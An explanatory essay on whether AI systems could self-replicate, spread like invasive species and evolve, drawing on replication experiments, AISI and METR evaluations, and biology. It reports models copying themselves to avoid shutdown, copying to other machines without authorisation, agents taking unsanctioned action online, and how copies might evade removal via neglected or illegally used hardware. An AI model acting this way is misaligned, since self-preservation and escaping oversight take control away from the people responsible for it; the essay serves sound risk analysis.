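The best-known experiments come from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues connected two open-weight models, each with about 70 billion parameters, to software that let them run commands. They told each model to start a copy of itself on the same machine and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five.

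Neither model refused. Some failures were basic. In three trials Llama did not work out how to copy itself, and in another a system shut down the model it was running on. In a separate demonstration that included instructions to pass the task on, a copy made a copy of itself.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 systems and a separate target environment. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded in 70 percent of trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30 percent. More capable systems tended to succeed more often, and no system that scored below about 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, succeeded. The team mainly chose open-weight models because a copy of any other model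 would still depend on the developer's servers.

The results are striking because these models were weak by the standards of December 2026. But the experimenters supplied most of what software spreading on its own would have to find. The systems had access to their own weights and valid login details for the target. They didn't have to pay for hardware, and nobody tried to track down the copies. The trials show that one copy can make another, which is necessary for a reproduction number above zero, but they are weak evidence about whether that number exceeds one.

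*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Shanghai AI Laboratory experiment in which 21 model variants each ran an online service. Each was told to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances. Eighteen variants started extra instances at least once, but most put them in the same group that the process was cutting, and it soon removed those too. A variant succeeded if it set up a separate group, which 14 never did. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70 percent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash went beyond three instances in 80 percent of trials but succeeded in only 20 percent, so a tendency to multiply is clearly different from an ability to survive. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights, so Claude's instances must still have depended on the company's servers.

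The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the steps of this process separately. Its RepliBench benchmark includes simplified tasks such as buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60 percent. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto new hardware and keep their access to it, which corresponds to the stage ecologists call establishment.

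Scores on separate tasks overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. If four independent steps each succeed 60 percent of the time, all four will succeed about 13 percent of the time. The odds are better if the system can retry and worse if its first mistake gets it caught. AISI judged that models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, as of February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length would grow about twelvefold between summer 2025 and December 2026. Models' ability to copy themselves may not improve at the same pace, but it uses many of the same skills.

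In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and it expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. METR had unusually good access, though a company could withdraw silently or redact what it had shared. A rogue deployment inside a developer would run on hardware the developer already pays for, an advantage that an escaped copy would not have.

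*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in controlled tests in 2026, models copied themselves to other machines without authorisation, though those with fewer than 30 billion parameters often failed to finish without help.

It is less clear whether a model would try any of this unprompted. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. But the researchers had built the scenario to test for this behavior, and had given the system a long-term goal that a shutdown would interrupt. Their result shows that models can copy themselves without being told to in a suitable setting, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

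### Could a copy pay its own way?

Trials in which agents run businesses give some evidence about the earnings in the example. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine and pays a small daily fee. The best models made money on average, but every model had some runs that failed, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule. In a real trial the same year, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods below cost and gave discounts.

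Models have become much better at long tasks since then, and a current one might well turn a profit. That would still fall short of what an ownerless copy needs, because Anthropic provided the shop with premises, a ready supply of customers and people to restock the shelves. An ownerless copy has to find its own customers, earn enough from them to pay for all its compute, and have somewhere to keep the money.

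An ownerless copy would also compete with copies that have owners. If many companies offer the same open-weight model, they bid the price of its work down towards the cost of the hardware. An ownerless copy pays the same for hardware and has no legal identity or reputation, so it can hardly charge more. Its surplus might be $1 a day instead of $10, and its reproduction number would then be a half.

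A copy that used hardware illegally and paid nothing for it would have a surplus of $60 a day and leave three copies even with a 20 percent daily chance of removal. The invasion story therefore looks weak on economic grounds if the software obeys the law, and stronger if it doesn't. But hosts and police would have a reason to look for illegal copies, so the formula needs a higher removal rate as well as a lower hardware cost.

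### Spread without evolution

The formula doesn't require the copies to differ, and some very successful invaders vary little genetically. Japanese knotweed, a tall East Asian plant, reached Europe in the mid-nineteenth century and North America before 1873. Its introduced populations have almost no genetic diversity, and biologists think they descend from a single female plant, according to *General-purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion* (2025). Throughout Europe, including Britain, the main variety is a single female clone. It produces seed only by crossing with related plants, as *New insights into the phylogenetic relationships of Japanese knotweed* (2023) explains. Otherwise it spreads when broken-off fragments take root.

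Natural selection requires inherited differences, and a single clone has very few. Knotweed could still cover a continent because plants with the same genes can grow differently in different conditions, which biologists call plasticity. Similarly, a general-purpose AI model can write code on one machine and answer customers on another with the same weights, so a population of identical copies could earn money in several ways without any change to the model.

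Evolution can still follow. The 2025 study compared plants from 55 native and 73 introduced populations in two shared gardens in China, and according to its title, higher plasticity in clonal growth evolved. Crosses with related species also restore genetic variation. In *Low genetic variation of invasive Fallopia spp*, Holm, Elameen and colleagues (2017) note high genetic variation in the hybrid. Müller and colleagues think AI could follow a comparable sequence, in which self-copying would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

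Clones share features that can help people stop them. Holm and colleagues call preventing the spread of fragments the most important control measure against knotweed, because nearly all of it spreads that way. Identical copies of an AI system would likewise share any traces that reveal them, at least until someone or something altered them.

### What holds software back

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The open-weight models that Liu and colleagues list range from 27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the largest takes up 500 gigabytes, and just holding it in memory takes seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At $2.00 per GPU-hour, they cost $336 a day, well beyond the budget of the copy in the example. The smallest takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits easily on one GPU.

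Big files are also conspicuous. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would make a lot of noise. O'Reilly also thought the test networks in such research were far easier to attack than a real company with even moderate monitoring. The objection about file size is a good one for large models in ordinary offices, but it is weaker for small models and in data centres where files of that size are routine.

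For now, the models small enough to copy easily are also the least able to replicate on their own. That protection weakens as small models improve. In October 2026 Anthropic said that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate. It expected them to spread slowly, but warned that they would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to switch off. Experts quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) disagreed about how seriously to take this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting paper. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considered the scenario reasonable to study but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

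The shortage of good hardware slows the software's spread because it raises the price of renting machines and means most powerful ones have an owner who wants to use them. Anyone paying for a GPU is likely to notice when it is running someone else's work. A copy is safer on an idle or neglected machine, but those machines are usually slower, and a copy that runs slowly earns less.

Detection and removal matter most, but the evidence on them is the thinnest. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes one case. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a single cyber challenge, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. If every host discovered intruders as readily and contained them as quickly,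 no copy would run long enough to pay for another. But AISI is a specialist body that was running the agents itself, and these agents had not copied themselves anywhere. A small firm with no security staff could take months to notice an intruder.

Differences between hosts can matter more than the average removal rate. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average, and nine hosts in ten remove 20 percent of copies a day while the tenth removes 2 percent. If copies land at random, each makes an average of 0.95 new copies before it is removed, so the population slowly dies out. If one copy in seven lands with a careless host instead of one in ten, the average rises to 1.14 and the population grows. A few neglected networks could therefore sustain a population that would die out almost everywhere else. Careless hosts could stop that growth by raising their daily removal rate from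 2 percent to just over 2.5 percent. Careful hosts would have to raise theirs from 20 percent to more than 30 percent to have the same effect.

The formula treats each removal as a separate event, but a large cloud company that identifies one copy can search for all the others and delete them together. For the population that doubles every nine days, a sweep that removes nine-tenths of the copies undoes about 30 days of growth. Sweeps would have to happen at least once a month to hold the numbers steady, and they would have to reach hosts who may not know they are running copies.

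## Checking the precedents from nature

Nobody has yet reported a self-sustaining population of AI systems, so there is no record of how often escaped AI systems establish one or what then happens to people. Writers instead use cases from biology, mainly invasive animals, the extinct mammals of South America, and the gorilla. Biologists have studied these cases closely, and some do not support the claims people cite them for.

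### How often introductions succeed

The Intergovernmental Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, published an assessment of invasive species in 2023. According to its *Media Release*, people have introduced more than 37,000 alien species to new regions, and more than 3,500 of them do serious harm. The cost exceeds $423 billion a year.

A little under a tenth of alien species are therefore harmful. The "tens rule", a rule of thumb in invasion biology, holds that about 10 percent of introduced species establish themselves and about 10 percent of those go on to spread. The IPBES figures seem to fit the second step, but they can't be used to test the first, because species that arrive and soon die out are rarely recorded.

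Studies that test the rule have mostly contradicted it. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents, and found that about 50 percent succeeded at each step. At that rate, 250 of the 1,000 species would spread, 25 times as many as under the tens rule. The true rate is probably lower, because records of birds released in Hawaii and Britain show that unreported failures inflate such estimates. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) covers 9,501 established plant species and 2,924 invasive ones. If the invasive plants are all among the established ones, about 31 percent of established plants have become invasive somewhere. Jeschke et al. (2012) reviewed six popular hypotheses about invasions and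 placed the tens rule among the less well supported.

Biologists haven't settled how often introduced species fail, even for plants and vertebrates, so that rate is a shaky basis for expecting most escaped AI systems to fail. Even a low success rate would be little comfort if escapes were common. If each escape had a 1 percent chance of founding a lasting population, 500 independent escapes would have a more than 99 percent chance of founding at least one. Escapes by copies of the same program would not be independent, though, because a single flaw could make all 500 fail.

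### What drives native species extinct

Invasive species have been a significant driver of 60 percent of documented plant and animal extinctions, according to IUCN, the conservation body whose Red List supplied the data. They were the sole driver of 16 percent, according to a figure from the same assessment listed by CETAF, a network of European natural history collections. The other 44 percent also had other causes, such as hunting or habitat loss.

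These figures cover every kind of harm invaders do, and competition seems to account for little of it. The ecologist Mark Davis argued in 2003 that competition from introduced species rarely drives natives extinct, while introduced predators and diseases often do. Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla warned in 2004 that invaders often arrive where people are already destroying habitat, which makes it hard to tell what caused a decline. In 2008 Dov Sax and Steven Gaines looked at islands, where introduced predators have wiped out many native animals. They found that competition from introduced plants had eliminated few native plants, even though oceanic islands now have about as many naturalised plant species as native ones.

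Competition is less deadly than predation partly because it can ease as the losing species becomes rare. The survivors crowd one another less, and they may survive in places that suit the competitor badly. Predation doesn't ease in this way if the predator has other prey. Cats that live mainly on rabbits can keep killing seabirds until none are left.

Competition may also be slow to cause extinctions. Sax and Gaines raised the possibility that many of the plant extinctions are still to come. A species can also lose most of its numbers without dying out, much as the translation service lost half its instances on the shared cluster. If people resemble the natives in these cases, an AI population that only competed for resources would be more likely to reduce their numbers and wealth than to eliminate them. Eliminating them would probably take a direct attack, which doesn't require sharing a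 niche with them.

### Red squirrels, grey squirrels and a virus

Britain's squirrels are a familiar example of a newcomer replacing a native species. People brought grey squirrels from North America several times between 1876 and 1929, according to *Grey Squirrel Density and Damage in Relation to the Presence of Predators*, and Britain now has about 2.7 million. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) puts the number of native red squirrels at 287,000. England has only about 39,000 reds, according to Hindustan Times' *A weapon that could help red squirrels in their Battle of Britain*. Greys are larger and eat a wider range of food, so the replacement looks like competitive exclusion.

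Red squirrels had collapsed once before without greys, almost vanishing from Scotland in the 18th century. *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* lists the suspected causes as the destruction of woodland, a colder climate and possibly disease. People then restocked Scotland with reds from England and Scandinavia, and the species reached its widest range in Britain around 1900.

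Grey squirrels also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom makes them ill but kills most red squirrels that catch it. Ecologists call it "apparent competition" when one species harms another by sustaining an enemy they share, such as a virus or a predator. In a simple census, it looks the same as competition for food.

Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014), in *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox*, had enough data to separate the effects of squirrelpox from those of competition with grey squirrels on the coast of Merseyside, in north-west England. Volunteers counted squirrels along fixed routes every March and October for about a decade, and the researchers examined dead squirrels for the virus. Between autumn 2007 and March 2009, the red population fell by 87 percent. Confirmed squirrelpox cases rose from an average of about six a year to more than 73 a year in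 2007 and 2008. Outbreaks were linked to falls in the red population's growth rate, but the density of greys was not.

This is good evidence that disease caused the crash. It is much weaker evidence that greys and reds don't compete, because trappers had kept greys scarce in the area, and volunteers recorded them no more than once on most of the routes. On the European mainland, where the virus is absent, reds still decline because greys take their food, according to *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks*. Models cited in *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* suggest that greys replace reds up to 25 times as fast when the greys carry the virus.

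Roberts and Heesterbeek (2021), in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems*, combined both effects by adding the virus to Lotka–Volterra-type equations. Suppose a wood could support 1 unit of greys alone or 0.8 units of reds alone. Without the virus, the two coexist, with greys at 0.78 and reds at 0.54. With the virus, reds die out. They can return only if culling or predators reduce the number of greys the wood can support to below about 0.72 units. If that number falls below 0.54, the virus disappears too, and below 0.32, so do the greys. In a wood that could support less than about 0.62 units of reds, greys replace them even without the virus. Roberts and Heesterbeek built the model to show how such systems behave, so the exact thresholds mean little for any real wood.

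A third species can also reverse the result. The pine marten, a relative of the weasel, preys mainly on greys in Scotland, and in the model enough martens can leave a wood with only reds. The Independent's *Grey squirrels could be given contraceptives to control invasive species* describes a project that released 35 martens in England's Forest of Dean between 2019 and 2021. The disease broke out again in 2026 at Formby, one of the places Chantrey and colleagues studied. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrel control funding for Formby reds* (2026) reports a grant of £299,986 for more grey squirrel control.

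Counting the nuts that grey squirrels ate would have missed the virus they spread to red squirrels. Measuring AI's share of electricity or land could miss harm in the same way. An AI population that used few resources might still do a great deal of damage by spreading something harmful, such as a security flaw that agents copied into thousands of programs and criminals then exploited. Building more power stations would not fix this kind of harm, just as extra nuts don't cure an infected squirrel.

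### Moravec's marsupials

The roboticist Hans Moravec took his precedent from much further back, when a land bridge joined North and South America. *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy's widely read essay of 2000, quotes his account. Moravec described South America's mammals as marsupials, whose young typically develop in a pouch. The newcomers from the north were placentals, such as cats and deer, whose young develop for longer in the womb. Moravec credited the placentals with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and wrote that they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

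Moravec thought that superior robots would "surely" do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people could pay.

Palaeontologists now date these events very differently. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collected 325 records of dispersal between the continents. Animals and plants were crossing occasionally 23 million years ago and continuously from about 15 million years ago, long before the land bridge was completed roughly 3 million years ago. The extinctions were also slow. The number of native mammal genera (groups of closely related species) in South America fell by 52 percent from the late Miocene to the Pliocene, two periods that together lasted nine million years.

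That last figure comes from an analysis of nearly 20,000 fossil finds by Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*. The result of the exchange was lopsided. About 45 percent of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 percent of those in North America, excluding Central America, came from the south. But Carrillo and colleagues found that mammals had crossed at similar rates in both directions, and that the immigrants had not diversified significantly faster in the south. The difference came from heavy extinction among the southern natives, many of which were not marsupials. Some natives did well. Sloths and armadillos moved north, as did a marsupial, an opossum that now lives in the United States and Canada.

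The best candidates for Moravec's story are the sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials that were South America's main mammal predators, some of them with sabre teeth. Placental carnivores from the north, including cats and dogs, later took over their role. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, found that the sparassodonts' decline began about 17 million years ago. Placental carnivores arrived between 9 and 3 million years ago, at least eight million years after that decline began. The sparassodonts' extinction rate rose when there were fewer kinds of prey, but it showed no significant link with the diversity of rival predators. The climate and the rise of the Andes also seem to have mattered.

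*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which a southern sabre-tooth and two northern ones lived, and concluded that the southern species probably never shared its range with either. The study is weak evidence by itself because it had only 28 fossil records for the main period.

Carrillo and colleagues consider predation a more plausible cause of the native hoofed mammals' extinction than competition, because these animals had not evolved alongside placental carnivores. The climate was also becoming cooler and drier, and a meteorite struck the Pampas around the time 37 percent of the genera there disappeared. In Azar's *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (2020), Carrillo calls the story that southern mammals were less competitive "an oversimplified version of what happened". Moravec could still be partly right, because a patchy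 fossil record can hide competition and most of the fossils come from the far south of the continent. But nobody has shown that superior competitors caused these extinctions.

Moravec's economic argument doesn't depend on the marsupial precedent, because it works through rising prices, which have no obvious parallel among fossil mammals. Without the precedent, though, he has little support for saying "surely". He also noted that real markets are not completely free, and he thought governments could tax robot industries and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

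### Gorillas and the loss of habitat

Moravec added in passing that humans have affected countless species in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell developed this idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, calling it "the gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now survive only to the extent that humans allow. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and independence alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

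People clear forest for farms, timber and mines, which destroys the places where gorillas' food grows. Little of this resembles two services competing for a cluster, because people have no use for most of the leaves and stems that gorillas eat. In the competition equations, clearing forest directly lowers the gorillas' carrying capacity. If a forest can support 1,000 gorillas and people clear 3 percent of what is left each year, it can support only about 400 after 30 years.

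One could call this competition for land, but it differs from the usual kind. Species with different diets can normally live side by side, but not if one of them replaces the whole habitat. An AI system has no use for wheat, but Bardi's solar panels could still replace a wheat field. Habitat conversion is therefore the better model for AI systems that could reshape the physical world for their own purposes. Ordinary competition is a better model for data centres in 2026, which buy electricity from the same grid as households.

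Human intelligence alone does not explain why gorillas are endangered. People with modern brains lived in Africa for many thousands of years without bringing gorillas close to extinction. The danger grew when people became far more numerous and acquired guns, roads and chainsaws. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human power comes from technology, but it is not very reassuring, because a capable AI system could use technology too. Habitat loss is not the only cause of the decline, since hunters and the Ebola virus have also killed great numbers of western gorillas, some of them in forests that were still standing.

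Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, because governments protect their forests and tourists pay to see the gorillas. This shows that a more capable species can protect a weaker one when it wants to. The gorillas had no say in the decision, which is what worries Russell. People are in a better position than the gorillas were, because they are building the AI that would be more capable than they are and can still decide not to.

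### The dispute over the word "invasion"

Conservationists disagree about how far to trust the language of invasion, even for plants and animals. In 2011 Davis and 18 other ecologists argued in *Nature* that conservationists should judge species by their effects rather than their origins. Daniel Simberloff replied on behalf of 141 scientists that most conservationists do not oppose introduced species as such, and that the damage may take decades to appear. Similarly, an AI system isn't harmful just because it is new, and a few years without visible harm would not prove it safe.

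Scientists also dispute whether biological invasions can be compared to human migration, as the journalist Carlyn Zwarenstein describes in Undark's *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk*. In 2025 one group suggested that the two had parallels worth exploring, and another answered that the comparison was scientifically flawed and open to political misuse. Zwarenstein sides with the critics, mainly because all humans belong to one species, so the arrival of migrants is nothing like the arrival of a new species in a food web. That objection doesn't apply to AI systems, which are a new kind of thing in the places they enter.

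In 2018, Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury argued that military metaphors blur facts with values and encourage a militaristic response. This criticism applies better to AI. Calling AI systems invaders suggests that people should destroy them, before anyone has shown that they spread unaided or do harm.

The metaphor can also draw attention away from those responsible for an introduction. Laura Meyerson, an editor of the journal *Biological Invasions*, told Zwarenstein that her field treats people as the ones who introduce organisms, never as the organisms introduced. For AI, the introducers are the companies that release models and the customers who install them. Biologists put much of their effort into preventing introductions, because keeping a species out is usually easier than removing it. Jeschke and Strayer likewise concluded from the 50 percent success rates they found that the crucial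 step in controlling invasive vertebrates is to introduce fewer of them.

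## Testing whether AI systems can evolve

One species can displace another without either evolving first, as when grey squirrels replaced red ones in much of Britain and people cleared gorilla forests. The claim that AI systems evolve therefore needs separate evidence. That evidence must show that AI variants differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of copies because of them.

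### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another, those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents that contribute a lot to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too. When all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

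The conditions don't require genes or a shortage of resources, although people often assume they do. Traits could be inherited through culture instead. Lewontin's example of selection without a shortage is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Starting from equal numbers, if one strain doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 30, the first outnumbers the second by eight to one after three hours.

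An evolving population also doesn't have to supply its own machinery. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The researchers supplied the building blocks and the enzyme that copies RNA, and occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When they added a chemical that interferes with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. The RNA evolved despite being at least as dependent on outside machinery as AI systems, which rely on data centres they did not build.

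*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development will meet all three conditions. Models vary because many developers build them and customers adapt them to different jobs. Some are copied more than others because people adopt the more accurate and cheaper ones. Hendrycks replaces inheritance with "retention", which requires only that each new version resemble earlier ones. A developer can achieve that by modifying an old model, reusing its training data or imitating a rival's product. Lewontin's 1985 version of the conditions, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, is stricter because it refers to offspring that resemble their parents.

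AI probably does meet the conditions for natural selection, but this establishes little, since Hendrycks's other examples include car designs, musical genres and legal systems. He accepts that most of these examples pose no comparable danger, because car designs are not agents and political parties cannot exist without people. For AI, he treats the strength of selection as the open question. It depends on how fast systems change, how many variants there are and how fiercely their makers compete.

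An appendix to Hendrycks's paper adds Godfrey-Smith's stricter requirement that the trait must help cause the difference in success. Suppose a rich company's models are widely copied because the company gives them away, and the models happen to write long answers. Long answers become more common, but they didn't cause the copying. Anyone who concluded that selection favours long answers would make a bad forecast about another company's models.

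### How much change selection produces

The Price equation measures the strength of selection. George Price, who had been a chemist, a science journalist and a computer developer before turning to evolution, published it in 1970. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of a trait in a parent, and *w* is the parent's relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. Δ*z* is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's. The first term, a covariance, is the part of the change due to selection, and it measures how much high values of the trait go together with leaving many copies. The second term is the part due to transmission, the average of Δ*z* weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

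For example, let the trait be the share of tasks in which an agent asks for extra compute. Two equally common variants have values of 0.2 and 0.8, so the average is 0.50. The first leaves 1 copy and the second 1.5. The average number of copies is 1.25, which makes their relative fitnesses 0.8 and 1.2. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *z*:

(0.8 × 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.8)/2 − 0.50 = 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06

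If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero, and the average rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If both variants had started at 0.50, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay at 0.50, even if one variant were copied more than the other.

Transmission can also outweigh selection. Suppose the developer retrains every new copy to request less compute, which lowers its trait value by 0.1. The transmission term is then −0.10 and the total change is −0.04, so the average falls to 0.46 even though selection still favours the variant that requests more compute.

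Without retraining, ten rounds of selection would bring the average to 0.79, but it could never pass 0.80. Selection can only make existing variants more common, which uses up the variation it depends on, so passing 0.80 would require new variants.

Gardner stresses that the equation defines selection but doesn't predict it. Critics have compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner thinks that is worth knowing if you are learning the game, and the equation is similarly useful for sorting out claims about AI. But it doesn't explain why a variant leaves 1.5 copies instead of 1, or predict whether the variant will still do so next year.

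### Why competition between copies is not enough

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* to argue that many things compete and copy themselves without evolving to any important degree. He was responding to the claim that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure, and he asked how much pressure they produce.

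Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new firms. But much of a firm's character comes from its senior officers, who aren't duplicated when the firm splits. If firms stop resembling their ancestors after four generations, the effects of any earlier selection are lost. DNA copying makes only about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread, and other genes can later build on it. In business, people design the complicated features, and bankruptcy only eliminates some of the results.

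Yudkowsky's other case is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. Its designers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. The machines could compete fiercely for raw material and still hardly evolve, because they would all be nearly the same. If the trait values in the worked example were 0.49 and 0.51 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, with the same numbers of copies, the average would rise by only 0.002, a thirtieth as much. The machines would also run out of material after a few generations, but evolution needs a steady turnover of births and deaths.

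His conditions for complex adaptation are much more demanding than Lewontin's. They include substantial variation in both traits and reproduction, a lasting link between the two, very faithful inheritance, and many generations in which newcomers replace a good part of the population.

No common way of producing AI systems clearly meets all of them. Copies of a weight file, like the encrypted machines, have excellent fidelity but no variation. Successive models from one developer are more like corporations, in that they vary a lot but have gone through few generations, and engineers and training produce most of the changes. Picking the best of 1,024 candidate models supplies only 10 bits of information, while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold more than a trillion. If an AI system soon showed complex survival skills, they would be much more likely to come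 from training or deliberate design than from accumulated selection.

A reader commented on the post that dangerous results need not be complex. In a population of a million self-copying machines, each with a circuit that stops it from copying, a mutation might disable the circuit in one machine. After 20 doublings, that machine's descendants would outnumber all the others. This takes a single step of selection and no new complex part. Yudkowsky's conditions are a good test of whether AI systems could evolve sophisticated new abilities, but too strict a test of whether a population could lose a safeguard.

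### Training is not selection

In training, an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts one model's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. People often say this "evolves" the model, but it resembles the development of a single organism, as when a puppy learns to sit without dogs evolving. Selection happens among models, when developers decide which to release, users which to adopt and regulators which to ban. Those choices determine how many instances of each model run and which models become the starting point for new ones.

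The two processes are harder to separate in AI than in dogs, because a copy of a trained model inherits everything the original learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics Lamarckian. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes it from Darwinian evolution, in which selection works on variants that already exist, and from a third kind, in which agents themselves decide where to search for improvements. In the Price equation, improvements that a new model gains through further training belong to the transmission term, so a lineage can change quickly without selection.

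*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that selection will become more important once AI systems design their successors. The traits of later systems would then depend partly on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. At least at first, though, people would decide which systems get compute, and therefore which lineages grow.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that AI researchers routinely use forms of selection but that heritable variation is missing. Many models are monolithic systems that cannot generate variation themselves, and selection without new variation makes a population more uniform. This argument is fair for one model on one company's servers, but much weaker for open-weight models, because thousands of people modify them.

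### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of these modified models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced which had descended from which. Most of their analysis concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data.

The trees show very uneven reproduction. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen children were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own.

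Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the models' metadata, the labels that record such things as licence, language and task. Models in the same family resembled one another more than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 10 at random, each child differs from its parent in 10 traits and from its sibling in about 19. Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same ways.

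Laufer and colleagues found that several traits tended to change in a consistent direction from parent to child models. Among about 320,000 parent-child pairs, 15 percent had different licences. One ordering of the 20 most common licences matched 84 percent of these changes, while random changes would have matched about half. Licences tended to become less restrictive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Tasks changed in 23 percent of pairs, and 95 percent of those changes followed a single order. Models that supported many languages had descendants that supported fewer, usually English. Documentation shrank by about half from parent to child.

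Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. They may be right, but a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term. Showing selection would require finding, for example, that models with permissive licences have more children. The family trees are therefore good evidence of inheritance and directed change, but weaker evidence of natural selection.

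These results are also evidence about labels, which may have little to do with how a model behaves. A developer can change a licence without changing the model's weights, and sibling models may look alike because the same software filled in their descriptions. About 30 percent of derivative models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Labels also change much faster than DNA. If 15 percent of licences change in each generation, only about 44 percent survive five generations unchanged.

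### Language models that reproduce

On Hugging Face, people copy the models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, a researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, asked whether a language model could itself reproduce and evolve, and compared five ways it might do so.

| How the model reproduces | What its offspring inherit | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
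| Writes out a "genome" that trains a new model | The text of the genome | Errors in writing it out | Evolves; selected parts adapt and the rest drifts |
| Copies its weights with random changes | The altered weights | The random changes | Dies out, stops changing, or adapts a little and stalls |
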